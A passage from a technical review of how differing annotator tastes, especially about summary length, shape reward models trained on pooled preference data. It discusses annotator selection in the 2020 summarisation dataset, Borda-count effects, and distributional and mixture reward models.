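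News studies find plenty of disagreement but don't tie it to length. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), annotators compared summaries by freelance writers with those of a language model. They agreed moderately about which was more informative (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32, where 0 again means chance), but much less about which they preferred overall (0.07). The study attributes this to individual tastes in style. One annotator had also written summaries for the study and usually rephrased the article, but preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, even though the model copied much more of the article's wording.

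Goyal and colleagues had three annotators for each article. GPT-3 was the clear favourite overall, but the three annotators unanimously chose it as best for fewer than 30% of the articles. Their written reasons also varied, and the researchers concluded that people value different properties in a summary. But each annotator judged only five articles, far too few to show whether any of them consistently preferred short summaries.

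Much better measurements exist for chatbot answers. In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, people from many countries wrote their own prompts and rated up to four models' answers to each one. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 participants. They measured 12 features, including length, formatting and refusals, and estimated how much each one mattered, holding the others constant.

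Length mattered most. An answer one standard deviation longer than usual for its prompt scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. The answers were short, with a median of 57 words, similar to many of the news summaries above. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 participants back two years later for *PRISM-X* and still found an average preference for longer answers. For the first answers in a conversation, each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57.

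Chen and colleagues then let the weight on length vary from person to person. They put everyone's ratings on a common scale, so that people would not seem to care more about length just because they used more of the 100 points. On that scale, the average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people have weights between 0.06 and 0.40, and about 9% have weights below zero, meaning they prefer shorter answers.

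Most people in PRISM seem to want longer answers, but some want them much more than others, and a small minority wants shorter ones. These differences are much less stark than those simulated in some tests of personalised reward models, where one group always chooses the longer summary and the other always chooses the shorter.

Participants could also comment on each conversation, and their comments point in the same direction. The researchers' software found requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%. The true shares are probably higher, because the software found only about a fifth of the requests that a human reader identified, though about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms.

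Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the researchers counted only earlier conversations. The estimated effect is large enough that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length a weight of about zero, although few if any participants were that consistent. The survey that participants took beforehand asked about priorities such as factuality, creativity and safety, but not about length. People's relative priorities in that survey did not predict how much length mattered to them.

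Length mattered more when the prompt was long, so people who usually write long prompts might only appear to prefer long answers. Chen and colleagues adjusted for prompt length, and the standard deviation stayed at 0.17. They also simulated data with no lasting differences between people, and none of the simulations produced evidence as strong as the real data did. However, a second method, which makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the distribution, was too imprecise to rule out that there are no differences. The case for stable differences therefore depends on the first statistical model being roughly right.

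Identifying what each participant prefers is even harder. Most had about six conversations, and the weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations were almost unrelated to those from the other half, with an average correlation of 0.02 across the 12 features. The researchers' simulations show that a correlation near zero is expected even if the differences are real, because six conversations contain so little information.

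Personal information also did little to help predict which answers people would prefer. The pooled model ranked 65.8% of pairs correctly. No kind of personal information raised that figure by more than 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model raised it by 1.11.

These results may not carry over to summaries. Someone who asks for a summary has already asked for something short, unlike someone who asks a chatbot an open question. That could make readers' length preferences more similar, or readers could disagree more because the task is to leave things out.

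The annotator identifiers in the 2020 release make a direct test possible. One could fit the regression from earlier in this section with a separate weight $\gamma_u$ for each annotator $u$. Suppose that one summary in a typical pair is about 35% longer than the other, which is a log ratio of 0.3. For close comparisons, the standard error of $\gamma_u$ after $n$ comparisons would then be roughly

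$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \times 0.25 \times 0.3^2}}$$

or 0.9 for 50 comparisons, 0.6 for 125 and 0.3 for 500. If the average weight were 1.25, as in the earlier illustration, and people varied as much relative to the average as they did in PRISM, the standard deviation between annotators would be about 0.9. Fifty comparisons would then give only a rough idea of what a person wants. The 100 or 150 per annotator that Xu and colleagues used for training would begin to separate people who like detail from people who like brevity, provided that each person's taste does not change too much from one post to the next.

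## How does the choice of annotators shape what is learned?

Estimating a separate length weight for each annotator can reveal a preference for short summaries only if some of the annotators have that preference. Most annotators for the 2020 release had to show that they agreed with the researchers before they could start, and they could lose the work if they stopped agreeing. An annotator with unusual views about length might have failed that test, adapted their judgments to it, or passed without adapting.

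Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired annotators because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. Several of them had learned to be careful about relying on annotators' preferences in an earlier project, where annotators preferred summaries that copied heavily from the source. The resulting model wrote summaries that the annotators rated highly but the researchers thought were fairly poor.

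### Hiring, training and dismissal

The researchers began by making many comparisons themselves. They hired a few annotators to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. They recruited that group through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and two data-labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge.

New annotators first did paid training on a shared set of summaries. Right after some of the comparisons, they learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, but give no figure for either threshold.

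The coaching continued after training. When annotators disagreed on pairs from the shared pool, the researchers showed them those cases to help them improve. Annotators discussed difficult comparisons in a chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasional video calls about disagreements. They kept good annotators for the whole project and dismissed the weakest. The process became more rigorous over time, so people who joined early may have been held to a lower standard.

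Stiennon's annotators earned an hourly wage, which gave them less reason to rush. But those who liked short summaries, and had noticed that the researchers didn't, could protect their jobs by choosing the longer one anyway. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers the opposite incentive, where annotators misreport their preferences to pull a shared model towards their own taste, and proposes charges that make honesty the best strategy.

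Agreement with the researchers also influenced which reward models the team kept. The team trained each model from several random starting points and kept the version that best predicted a set of validation comparisons. That set included only annotators' confident choices, which the team expected to match its own choices 80% of the time.

### What annotators learned to look for

Of the six qualities of a good summary in the team's instructions, essence, meaning how well the summary represents the post, ranks first and conciseness ranks fifth. If the bicycles matter to the post, an annotator who chose the shorter beach summary only because it was short would be putting conciseness above essence.

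The instructions left the trade-offs to practice and feedback, so annotators had to work out from the researchers' choices how much detail was too much. The researchers also often disagreed with each other, so the feedback can't have taught one exact balance between detail and brevity.

The team also published an optional, anonymous survey of its annotators. Of the 21 who responded, 62% were women, 43% were white and 24% were Southeast Asian. By nationality, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. Two thirds were under 40, nobody was 60 or older, and about 85% had a university degree.

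The 21 survey respondents may be only about 28% of the annotators. Shashidhar and colleagues counted 53 annotators in the training split and 63 in the validation split, with 40 in both, which makes 76 people if each identifier belongs to a different person. The survey also had no questions about how people read or how much detail they like, so even a complete set of responses would not have shown whether the team had hired people with different tastes in summaries.

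The team regularly checked for drift and found no clear change in the group's preferences. But the annotators they tracked had already completed their training, so the check would not detect any change in taste that the training caused. It could also miss a shift towards brevity if the imitation-trained model's summaries and the Reddit users' own were about equally long.

### How a threshold can remove a taste

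An agreement test can unintentionally filter out a preference. The following example illustrates this but is not a finding about the 2020 dataset.

Suppose the researchers prefer the longer summary in 65% of pairs. An applicant who always chooses the longer summary will agree with them 65% of the time, and one who always chooses the shorter will agree 35% of the time. Suppose also that 70 out of 100 applicants always choose the longer summary and the other 30 always choose the shorter. If the researchers require 60% agreement, and the test is long enough for luck not to matter, all 70 pass and all 30 fail. A reward model trained on the remaining annotators' choices would learn that longer summaries are always preferred, because the data would include no choices from the 30 who prefer shorter ones.

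Real applicants don't follow such rigid rules, and the real researchers had a weaker preference for longer summaries. When comparing pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation-trained model, they chose the longer one 55.5% of the time, with a standard error of about 4 points. The annotators did so 54.4% of the time. Selection and training may have brought the annotators' preferences closer to the researchers', or the two groups may never have differed much.

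A milder version of the example is more realistic. Suppose one summary is clearly better in half of the pairs, and everyone chooses it. In the other half, applicants who like detail always choose the longer summary and those who like brevity always choose the shorter one, while the researchers choose the longer one 55.5% of the time. The applicants who like detail then agree with the researchers on about 78% of all pairs, and those who like brevity on about 72%.

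The effect of screening annotators depends on the threshold. If the researchers require 65% agreement on a test of 100 comparisons, nearly everyone passes and the pool hardly changes. If they require 75%, most of the people who like detail pass and most of those who like brevity narrowly fail, which turns a 70/30 pool into roughly 85/15.

Agreement with the researchers is an imperfect measure of skill. Using the same numbers, someone who likes detail but answers a fifth of the pairs at random also agrees with them about 72% of the time. An agreement threshold cannot separate that person from a careful annotator who likes brevity.

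### Is selection worth it?

The main argument for selecting and training annotators is that it reduces error, since people can learn to miss less in a post. It also gives everyone the same task. Without a shared idea of what "better" means, one annotator might favor faithful copying while another favors good prose, and a reward model trained on their pooled judgments would learn a compromise that nobody had asked for. The earlier project had shown that this could turn out badly.

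The main argument against guiding annotators closely is that the researchers' taste can replace the annotators'. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a personalised reward model, raises this concern about the 2020 data and several datasets of choices between images. It argues that a strict rubric makes data uniform because people apply its criteria instead of expressing their own preferences. It also points to the monitoring of annotators' performance and the large share of data that comes from a few people.

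Their evidence is indirect. On one of the image collections, a version of their model that assumed everyone shared the same taste already outperformed the best earlier model. This could be because people's preferences were uniform, or because there were too few choices per person to reveal their differences. For the 2020 summaries, the word "strict" also fits the feedback and dismissals better than it fits the written rubric, which left the hardest trade-offs open.

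Stiennon's team considered a good summary fairly easy to define, but thought that researchers' choices were probably the wrong standard for tasks on which people might disagree about how a model should behave. For those tasks, it recommended involving members of the affected groups in defining good behaviour and hiring them as annotators. But summarisation may partly be such a task too, since trained annotators split almost evenly over the example of the anxious bride-to-be.

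Dropping the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model, as it should have if agreement mainly measured skill. This is only weak evidence against selection in general, because those annotators had already passed a first test that had probably removed the worst applicants. But it suggests that lower agreement was a poor reason to discard comparisons from annotators who had passed.

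### Choosing the most prolific annotators

Li and colleagues, who later used the dataset to study personalised reward models, selected annotators again, this time by how many comparisons they had made. They kept only pairs in which both summaries came from imitation-trained models, then trained on comparisons from the ten annotators who had made the most. Those ten had made 23,299 comparisons, or about 2,330 each, while the next thirty had made about 490 each. The same ten made only 30% of the comparisons in the validation data, and the rest came from people outside the training group.

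Park and colleagues used only the top five annotators and cut each person's data to match the smallest of the five datasets. This gives those five equal weight but still leaves out the other annotators' preferences.

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) used a more inclusive rule, removing only annotators with fewer than 50 comparisons. This left 40 people with about 3,750 comparisons each, whom they divided at random into 20 seen and 20 unseen annotators. They repeated the experiment with 20 different divisions, so their results depend less on who was in the training group.

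However, their figures suggest that the rule was stricter than it sounds. Forty people with 3,750 comparisons each would have made 150,000 in total, the same as the 40 annotators whom Shashidhar and colleagues found in both splits. The other 36 annotators made about 29,000 comparisons, or 800 each on average, so they can't all have made fewer than 50. Most likely, Cai's team required at least 50 comparisons in each split. Since the validation split consists mostly of later evaluations, that rule would exclude many people who left early or joined late, even if they had made hundreds of comparisons.

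Choosing prolific annotators makes sense because researchers need many choices by one person, some for training and others for testing, to find out whether a model can learn that person's taste. But the most prolific annotators are not a representative sample. An annotator's volume depends on when they joined, how fast they worked, how many hours they had and whether the researchers kept them, so those at the top of the ranking tend to be the people who satisfied the researchers for longest. If annotators who liked brevity were more likely to lose their jobs, they would be rarer in the top ten than in the full group, which had itself already been selected.

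Even a random group of five or ten could easily miss a minority. If 9% of summary annotators preferred brevity, as an estimated 9% of PRISM participants did, a random group of five would include none of them 62% of the time, a group of ten 39% of the time, and a group of forty 2% of the time. When a group of five includes one, that person makes up 20% of the group, more than twice the minority's real share.

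Such small groups also may not meet an assumption behind some personalised models. Park and colleagues represent each person's taste as a list of weights on features that everyone shares. Their proof that pooling people's data helps to learn those features assumes that tastes are diverse enough to cover every dimension of the space of weights. Five people can cover at most five dimensions, and if they have all learned to judge by the same standard, they may differ too little along some of those dimensions to be of much use.

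### Experts and crowdworkers

Having two differently selected groups judge the same pairs is a direct way to measure the effect of recruitment. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, in which two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of the pairs, so Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too.

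The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. On most of those, one group called a tie and the other chose a winner, but on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs they chose opposite winners. Jha considers 9.2% a minimum because people probably found these pairs easier to judge than the rest. Including the rest requires a rule for settling split votes, and the share of opposite winners then ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule.

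It is less clear how much of this reflects a real difference between experts and crowdworkers. If all four annotators came from one population and each picked the favourite 83% of the time (the rate that would produce the 72% agreement in the summary data), two unanimous pairs would still choose opposite winners about 8% of the time by chance, and 9.2% is not much higher. A better baseline would compare two pairs of experts with each other, but MultiPref has only two experts for each pair of answers.

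Jha also examined MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark for which the authors and experts they recruited judged some of the same answers. This is closer to the relationship between Stiennon's researchers and their annotators, although the task is different. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the authors and experts gave different verdicts 30.5% of the time and chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

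Despite these disagreements, the two groups ranked the six models in each dataset in the same order. Some disagreements cancel out when averaged over many pairs, and most of the models in MultiPref were far enough apart that the remaining disagreements did not change their order. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed a model's win rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

Jha warns against relying on this stability. Two of the MultiPref models were only 0.8 points apart and had an estimated 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha repeatedly resampled the pairs, at least one model changed position in 28% of the samples. With ten models spread over the same range, the estimated chance of a change rises to 86%, and with twenty it is almost certain.

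Two groups of annotators can also rank models identically while disagreeing completely about length. Suppose two models write equally good summaries, and each writes the longer one in half of the pairs. Annotators who always choose the longer summary will give each model a 50% win rate, and so will annotators who always choose the shorter one, even though the two groups disagree on every pair.

A reward model learns from the individual pairs, so it would learn opposite preferences from these two groups. Jha expects reward models to be sensitive to the choice of annotators for this reason, but did not train any. The closest test used three language models as judges of the MultiPref answers. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, but it could arise because the experts were less consistent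 rather than because they wanted something different. Either way, one of these judges would seem more accurate to a developer who checked it against crowdworkers than to one who checked it against experts.

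## What does a single reward model do with conflicting preferences?

Suppose that 70 of 100 annotators choose the longer of two summaries and 30 choose the shorter. When a single reward model is trained on all 100 choices, 70 of them raise the longer summary's score and 30 lower it. The score settles where these opposing effects balance.

Write $s$ for the longer summary's score minus the shorter one's, and $q$ for the share of labels that favour the longer one. The average loss on this pair is

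$$-\,q\log\sigma(s)-(1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)$$

Suppose a fraction $q$ of people prefer the longer of two summaries, and $s$ is the reward model's score for the longer summary minus its score for the shorter one. The slope of the expected cross-entropy loss with respect to $s$ is $\sigma(s)-q$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(s)=q$. With $q$ = 0.7, the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and the model predicts that every person will choose the longer summary with probability 0.7.

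Li and colleagues prove this as a lemma and call the result majority voting. The name fits the ranking, since the longer summary gets the higher reward whether people prefer it 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. But the gap between the two rewards still depends on the size of the majority, and is 0.04 in the first case and 4.6 in the second.

Training the policy removes much of that information. Under the penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the odds of writing one summary instead of another by $e^{s/\beta}$. With Stiennon's $\beta$ of 0.05, a reward gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds by about 20 million. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but a 70/30 split among annotators still does not produce a policy that writes the shorter summary 30% of the time.

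A second lemma concerns who bears the error. Let $w$ be the majority's share of the labels, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that someone in the majority and someone in the minority choose the longer summary. The pooled prediction is $wp_1+(1-w)p_2$, which misses the two groups' true probabilities by

$$(1-w)\,|p_1-p_2| \quad\text{and}\quad w\,|p_1-p_2|$$

respectively. If 70% always choose the longer summary and 30% never do, the prediction is off by 0.3 for the majority and 0.7 for the minority. If the majority grows to 90%, the errors become 0.1 and 0.9, so the remaining minority is represented even worse. Milder tastes shrink both errors but keep their ratio. For example, if the majority chooses the longer summary 80% of the time and the minority 30%, the prediction is 0.65, which is off by 0.15 and 0.35.

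### Labels, people and similar pairs

A reward model trained on pooled labels gives each label equal weight, so annotators who label more comparisons have more influence on it. Suppose seven of ten annotators always choose the longer summary and the other three always choose the shorter one. If the seven make 200 comparisons each and the three make 500 each, only 48% of the labels favour the longer summary, and the model slightly favours shorter summaries.

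In Li's test, the share of annotators with a preference for longer summaries happened to be close to the share of comparisons they had made. The researchers assigned that preference to seven of the ten most prolific annotators, and those seven had made 71% of the training comparisons. In a larger version, 26 of 40 annotators (65%) had the preference and made 68% of the comparisons.

The calculation also assumes that many people judged the same pair, but most pairs in the 2020 release have one label. For a pair with one label, the lemma gives a vote share of 0 or 1 and an infinite gap between the scores. A reward model doesn't normally learn an infinite gap, because it can't fit every pair separately and has to rely on features that many pairs share, such as length or coverage. If annotators choose the longer summary in 700 of 1,000 similar pairs with one label each, the model learns roughly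 the same gap as it would from one pair with 1,000 labels split 700 to 300.

A single reward model combines annotators' preferences like a vote only if the text doesn't indicate who judged it. If annotators who liked brevity received most of the posts about relationships, the model could learn to favor short summaries of those posts as if all annotators preferred them. Assigning posts to annotators at random prevents this.

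### More than two summaries

Li's proof lets the score gap for each pair vary freely, but a reward model gives each summary one score. This matters when a post has, say, a short, a medium and a long summary. If 70% of people always choose the longer of any two and 30% always choose the shorter, the longer summary wins 70% of the time in all three pairs. No set of scores can reproduce this. A gap of 0.85 predicts a 70% win rate, so if long leads medium and medium leads short by 0.85 each, long leads short by 1.7, which predicts 85%.

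With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best fit gives summaries adjacent in length scores that differ by 0.58. It predicts that each summary beats the next shorter one 64% of the time, and that the long summary beats the short one 76% of the time. All three predictions are wrong, but they average to the correct overall win rate for each summary. For example, the long summary is correctly predicted to win 70% of its comparisons.

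Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if all pairs are compared equally often, a pooled model ranks outputs by the average share of people who prefer each one to its rivals. This is the Borda count, a long-established voting rule. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity.

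The Borda winner can differ from the majority's favourite. Suppose 60% of people rank the summaries long, medium, short, and the other 40% rank them medium, short, long. The long summary beats each of the others 60% of the time. The medium one beats the long one only 40% of the time but always beats the short one, so it averages 70% and gets the highest score, even though most people prefer the long one. Pooling these preferences also gives the 60% a reason to lie, because the long summary would win if they claimed to like the medium one least.

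Pooling also loses information about how strongly people feel. Suppose the longer summary is worth 1 point more than the shorter one to 70% of people and 3 points less to the other 30%. On average, it is worth 0.2 points less. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the majority chooses the longer summary 73% of the time and the minority 5% of the time, so it wins about 53% of comparisons and the reward model scores it higher. However much the minority dislikes the longer summary, the probability that they choose it can't fall below zero.

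Siththaranjan's team illustrates the problem with a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but the grant matters a great deal to the few who need it. The team proves that no method can reliably rank outputs by average value from such comparisons alone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and shows that DPO also follows the Borda count.

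### Error or taste

All this assumes that the 30% really prefer the shorter summary. If they wanted the longer one and picked the shorter one by mistake, the pooled model correctly predicts that each person will choose the longer summary 70% of the time, and a policy that writes longer summaries suits everyone.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices on a pair, however many there are, determine only the vote share. Such choices cannot distinguish the three populations in the table, because the vote share is 70/30 in all of them.

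| Population | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with their own earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% always choose the longer summary and 30% always choose the shorter | 42% | 0% |
| Everyone wants the longer summary but picks the wrong one 30% of the time | 42% | 42% |
| 40% always choose the longer summary and 60% have no preference and guess | 42% | 30% |

The first column of figures is the same in every row, but the gap between the two columns is not. To state exactly what that gap measures, count a choice of the longer summary as +1 and of the shorter as −1, and let $m$ be a person's average over many hypothetical repetitions. Then

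$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(m)$$

where the $D$s are the two disagreement rates and the variance is taken across people. For the population with fixed tastes, the variance is 0.84 and the gap is 42 points. For the one that makes errors, both are zero.

Saravanan and colleagues recommend letting annotators say that they have no preference, because repeated choices do not reveal whether an inconsistent person is guessing or making mistakes. In their simulations, a rule based on anonymous choices did little better than chance at deciding whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise or ask for more information. With repeated choices and a "no preference" option, the rule usually decided correctly.

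The result for repeated judgements assumes that, for a given person, the second judgement is independent of the first. Annotators who remember their earlier answer and repeat it would make errors look like stable tastes. Stable differences between annotators can also arise because they consistently interpret the instructions differently, not because their tastes differ.

### Confident scores on contested pairs

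If people split evenly over two outputs, a pooled model should at least give them similar scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether reward models do this on real choices between chatbot answers. They used MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. For HelpSteer2, they assumed each annotator preferred the answer they rated higher.

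The researchers called a pair contested if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the contested pairs and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair. The most common was length and level of detail, which contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other 53. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

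This is some of the best evidence that people disagree about length in particular, but the researchers inferred the causes from the text instead of asking the annotators. They also didn't check whether the people who preferred the 53-word answer usually preferred short answers.

One study trained reward models on each of its datasets in two ways, using either the majority's choice for each pair of answers or every annotator's label separately, and compared their scores on 500 held-out pairs. A model trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings separated contested answers almost as sharply as it separated a clear winner from a clear loser. It scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 points apart when they disagreed, and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite answers. When most annotators called a tie, the gap was only 0.86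 points.

Training on every label made the reward model less confident, but Zhang and colleagues found that its scores still did not distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. On MultiPref pairs with a clear winner, the model's average predicted probability for the answer it scored higher fell from 79% to 67%. Its confidence also fell on ties.

This is consistent with the lemma, which implies a gap of zero for an even split only when the pair is in the training data. These pairs were new. To give a new contested pair similar scores, a model would have to predict from the text that people will disagree, and training it to give a single score does little to teach it this. If longer answers usually win, the model will give the 356-word answer a much higher score, even though a large difference in length is what divides people.

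The team treated a small gap in scores as a sign of disagreement, then calculated how often a contested pair had a smaller gap than an agreed one. Guessing would give 50%. The single-score models got 40 to 49%, and two much larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, did no better.

### Scores with a spread

One remedy is to predict how much opinions of an output vary as well as how good it is on average. In Siththaranjan's version, the reward model gives each output a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\delta$. The probability that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

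$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\delta_a^2+\delta_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same part here as the logistic function in Bradley–Terry. Training maximises the probability of the observed choices, as before, and needs no annotator identifiers.

The win rate for a single pair of outputs isn't enough to determine the spread. A 70% win rate fits a difference in means of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1, but it also fits a difference of 5.2 with a combined spread of 10. The model has to compare results against several rivals, either for the same output or for similar ones. Suppose two summaries have a mean of 0, but one has a spread of 0.5 and the other, more divisive one has a spread of 3. Each is compared with two rivals that have means of −1 and +1 and spreads of 0.5. The first summary beats the weaker rival 92% of the time and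 the stronger one 8% of the time, while the divisive summary beats them 63% and 37% of the time.

However, a summary that annotators found confusing and judged at random would show the same pattern. A large spread may therefore mean that people want different things, that the summary is hard to judge, or both.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on chatbot comparisons in which annotators followed instructions to choose the more helpful answer in half the cases and the less harmful one in the other half. They calculated how much of the variation in value was due to the answers rather than to hidden context. The share was 89% for a model trained only on the helpfulness choices, 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness choices, and 53% for one trained on both without labels showing which instructions applied.

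A second version of the method, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, gave 63%, 53% and 41%. Both versions detected the mixing. But the second gave the same 53% for unmixed harmlessness data as the first gave for the mixture, so the figures are useful only for comparing datasets under the same version. Two contradictory sets of instructions are also probably easier to detect than a modest difference in taste.

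The formula also treats a person's opinions of two outputs as unrelated, which is a serious problem when the summaries are similar. Suppose two long summaries are identical except that one contains a typo. People may disagree strongly about whether they want a long summary, but nearly everyone will choose the one without the typo. If both summaries have a large spread, the formula predicts a vote close to 50/50. To fit the lopsided vote, training has to shrink the spreads, which hides the disagreement about length. Pairs like this may be common in the 2020 release, where nearly half of the training comparisons are between two summaries from the same model.

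Zhang's team addressed this by letting the two opinions be correlated, more strongly when more annotators called the pair a tie. They also used the strength of each preference and trained the model to predict the distribution of annotators' answers. On MultiPref, this model identified the preferred answer 66.4% of the time, about the same as a standard reward model (66.3%). It ranked a contested pair as more contested than an agreed one 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard model. Siththaranjan's version did so 55% of the time, but identified the preferred answer only 53% of the time.

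On HelpSteer2, the best detector predicted the distribution of the five possible ratings. It reached 65%, so it would still miss many disagreements or raise many false alarms. These methods would also be harder to apply to the 2020 summaries, because Zhang's team could learn from several judgements of every pair.

### Mixtures without names

A mixture of reward functions tries to describe the competing preferences themselves, which a spread cannot do. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, assume that each choice comes from one of $K$ hidden groups, each with its own reward function $r_k$:

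$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2)\big)$$

The weights $w_k(x)$ add up to one and can depend on the prompt, so two groups can be weighted 70/30 on one kind of post and 90/10 on another. Training fits the weights and the reward functions together, without labels for which group made each choice.

Two groups are enough to fit the example with short, medium and long summaries. One group's reward function strongly favours length and has a weight of 0.7, and the other's strongly favours brevity and has a weight of 0.3. The mixture then predicts that people will prefer the longer summary 70% of the time in all three pairs, which no single set of scores could do.

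Shen's team also proves that a single reward function has an error that no amount of data or flexibility can remove. Its average loss is at least

$$2\rho K V + H$$

Here $\rho$ is the smallest group's share, and $V$ is the variance between groups in the probability of choosing the first output. $H$ is the loss that would remain even if the model knew each group's probabilities exactly. If the longer summary comes first in every pair, and 70% of people always choose it while the other 30% never do, then $\rho$ is 0.3, $K$ is 2, $V$ is 0.25 and $H$ is zero, so the loss is at least 0.3. The lowest loss a single score can actually reach on such a pair is 0.61.

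A mixture would have the same loss of 0.61 on this pair, because it too can only predict 70% for an anonymous choice. The proof compares the single model with one that is given the chooser's group, so the error comes from lacking that information. A mixture can avoid the error only if something identifies the person's group.

In the experiments, the "groups" were criteria, not people. The team took answers that had been rated on qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, turned each rating into a choice, and combined the choices without saying which quality each was based on. On one dataset, the mixture's ten reward functions clearly specialised. One matched every choice based on clarity and conciseness, but only 33% of those based on creativity. Another matched 28% of the clarity and conciseness choices and 90% of the creativity choices. A single reward function matched 47% and 68%, respectively.

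Shen and colleagues trained the model on 50 labelled examples for each criterion, then gave it a written description of what the user wanted so that it could decide which reward function to use. Average accuracy rose from 66% for the single reward function to 82%. On HelpSteer2 it rose only from 76% to 78%. The mixture can therefore separate conflicting standards without being given their names, but it needed extra information to apply the right one. Criteria that differ this sharply may also be easier to separate than the tastes of real annotators.

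### Two options or three

Good predictions don't guarantee that a mixture has found the true groups. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a simple counterexample. They describe each output by a list of features and each person by a list of weights $\beta$ on those features (unrelated to the penalty $\beta$ above). Suppose half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half has exactly opposite weights. For any two outputs whose scores differ by $d$ for the first half, the chance that a random person prefers the first output is

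$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(d)+\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-d)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

People's choices split evenly on every pair of summaries, just as they would if nobody cared about any of the features. If each person makes only one choice, even data from infinitely many people would not be enough to tell whether their preferences conflict or they don't care.

An uneven split has the same problem. If 70% of people like length and 30% dislike it equally strongly, the longer summary wins with probability $0.7\,\sigma(d)+0.3\,\sigma(-d)$, which equals $0.4\,\sigma(d)+0.3$. A population in which 40% like length and 60% have no preference gives the same probability, whatever the difference in length. So does a population in which everyone likes length but answers 60% of comparisons at random. Data on many different pairs can still rule out the possibility that everyone follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with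 the same preference. If they did, the longer summary's share would approach 100% as the difference in length grew, but here it never passes 70%.

Asking people to choose the best of three summaries separates some of these cases. If preferences are strong, the two populations would choose as follows:

| Population | Longer wins in any pair | Best of three: long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
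| 70% like length, 30% like brevity | 70% | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| 40% like length, 60% have no preference | 70% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Given a short, a medium and a long summary, people with strong preferences for more or less length never choose the medium one, but people who guess choose it a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 theorem from economics, which shows that choices among three or more options can reveal the full distribution of weights, even if each person chooses only once.

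The theorem assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, that the options vary enough in those features, and that people's tastes are unrelated to which options they see. It also assumes an unlimited number of people who choose according to a version of the Bradley–Terry model extended to more than two options. Careless annotators violate this last assumption, so choices among three options would not by themselves distinguish someone with no preference from someone who wasn't paying attention.

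The researchers tested the idea with simulated people of three types, two of which had opposite preferences. Each person made one choice among short phrases describing personality traits, and an algorithm then tried to identify the types and train a model for each. When people chose among three phrases instead of two, the models' accuracy rose from 52% and 55% to 58% for the two opposed types, but fell from 65% to 63% for the third. Models trained with the true types known reached 71 to 77%, so three options helped only a little in practice.

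Another solution is to collect many choices from each person and record who made them. Chidambaram et al. show that a person's weights can then be recovered from ordinary two-way comparisons if they are varied enough. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, so this is impractical for a reward model with thousands of them. But a length preference is a single weight, and the 2020 release may have enough comparisons per annotator to estimate it.

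## How can a reward model learn each annotator's length preference?

A separate reward model for each annotator would have to learn even what everyone agrees on, such as that invented facts are bad, from one person's few hundred comparisons. It would also need its own copy of the network, or at least of the parts that training changes.

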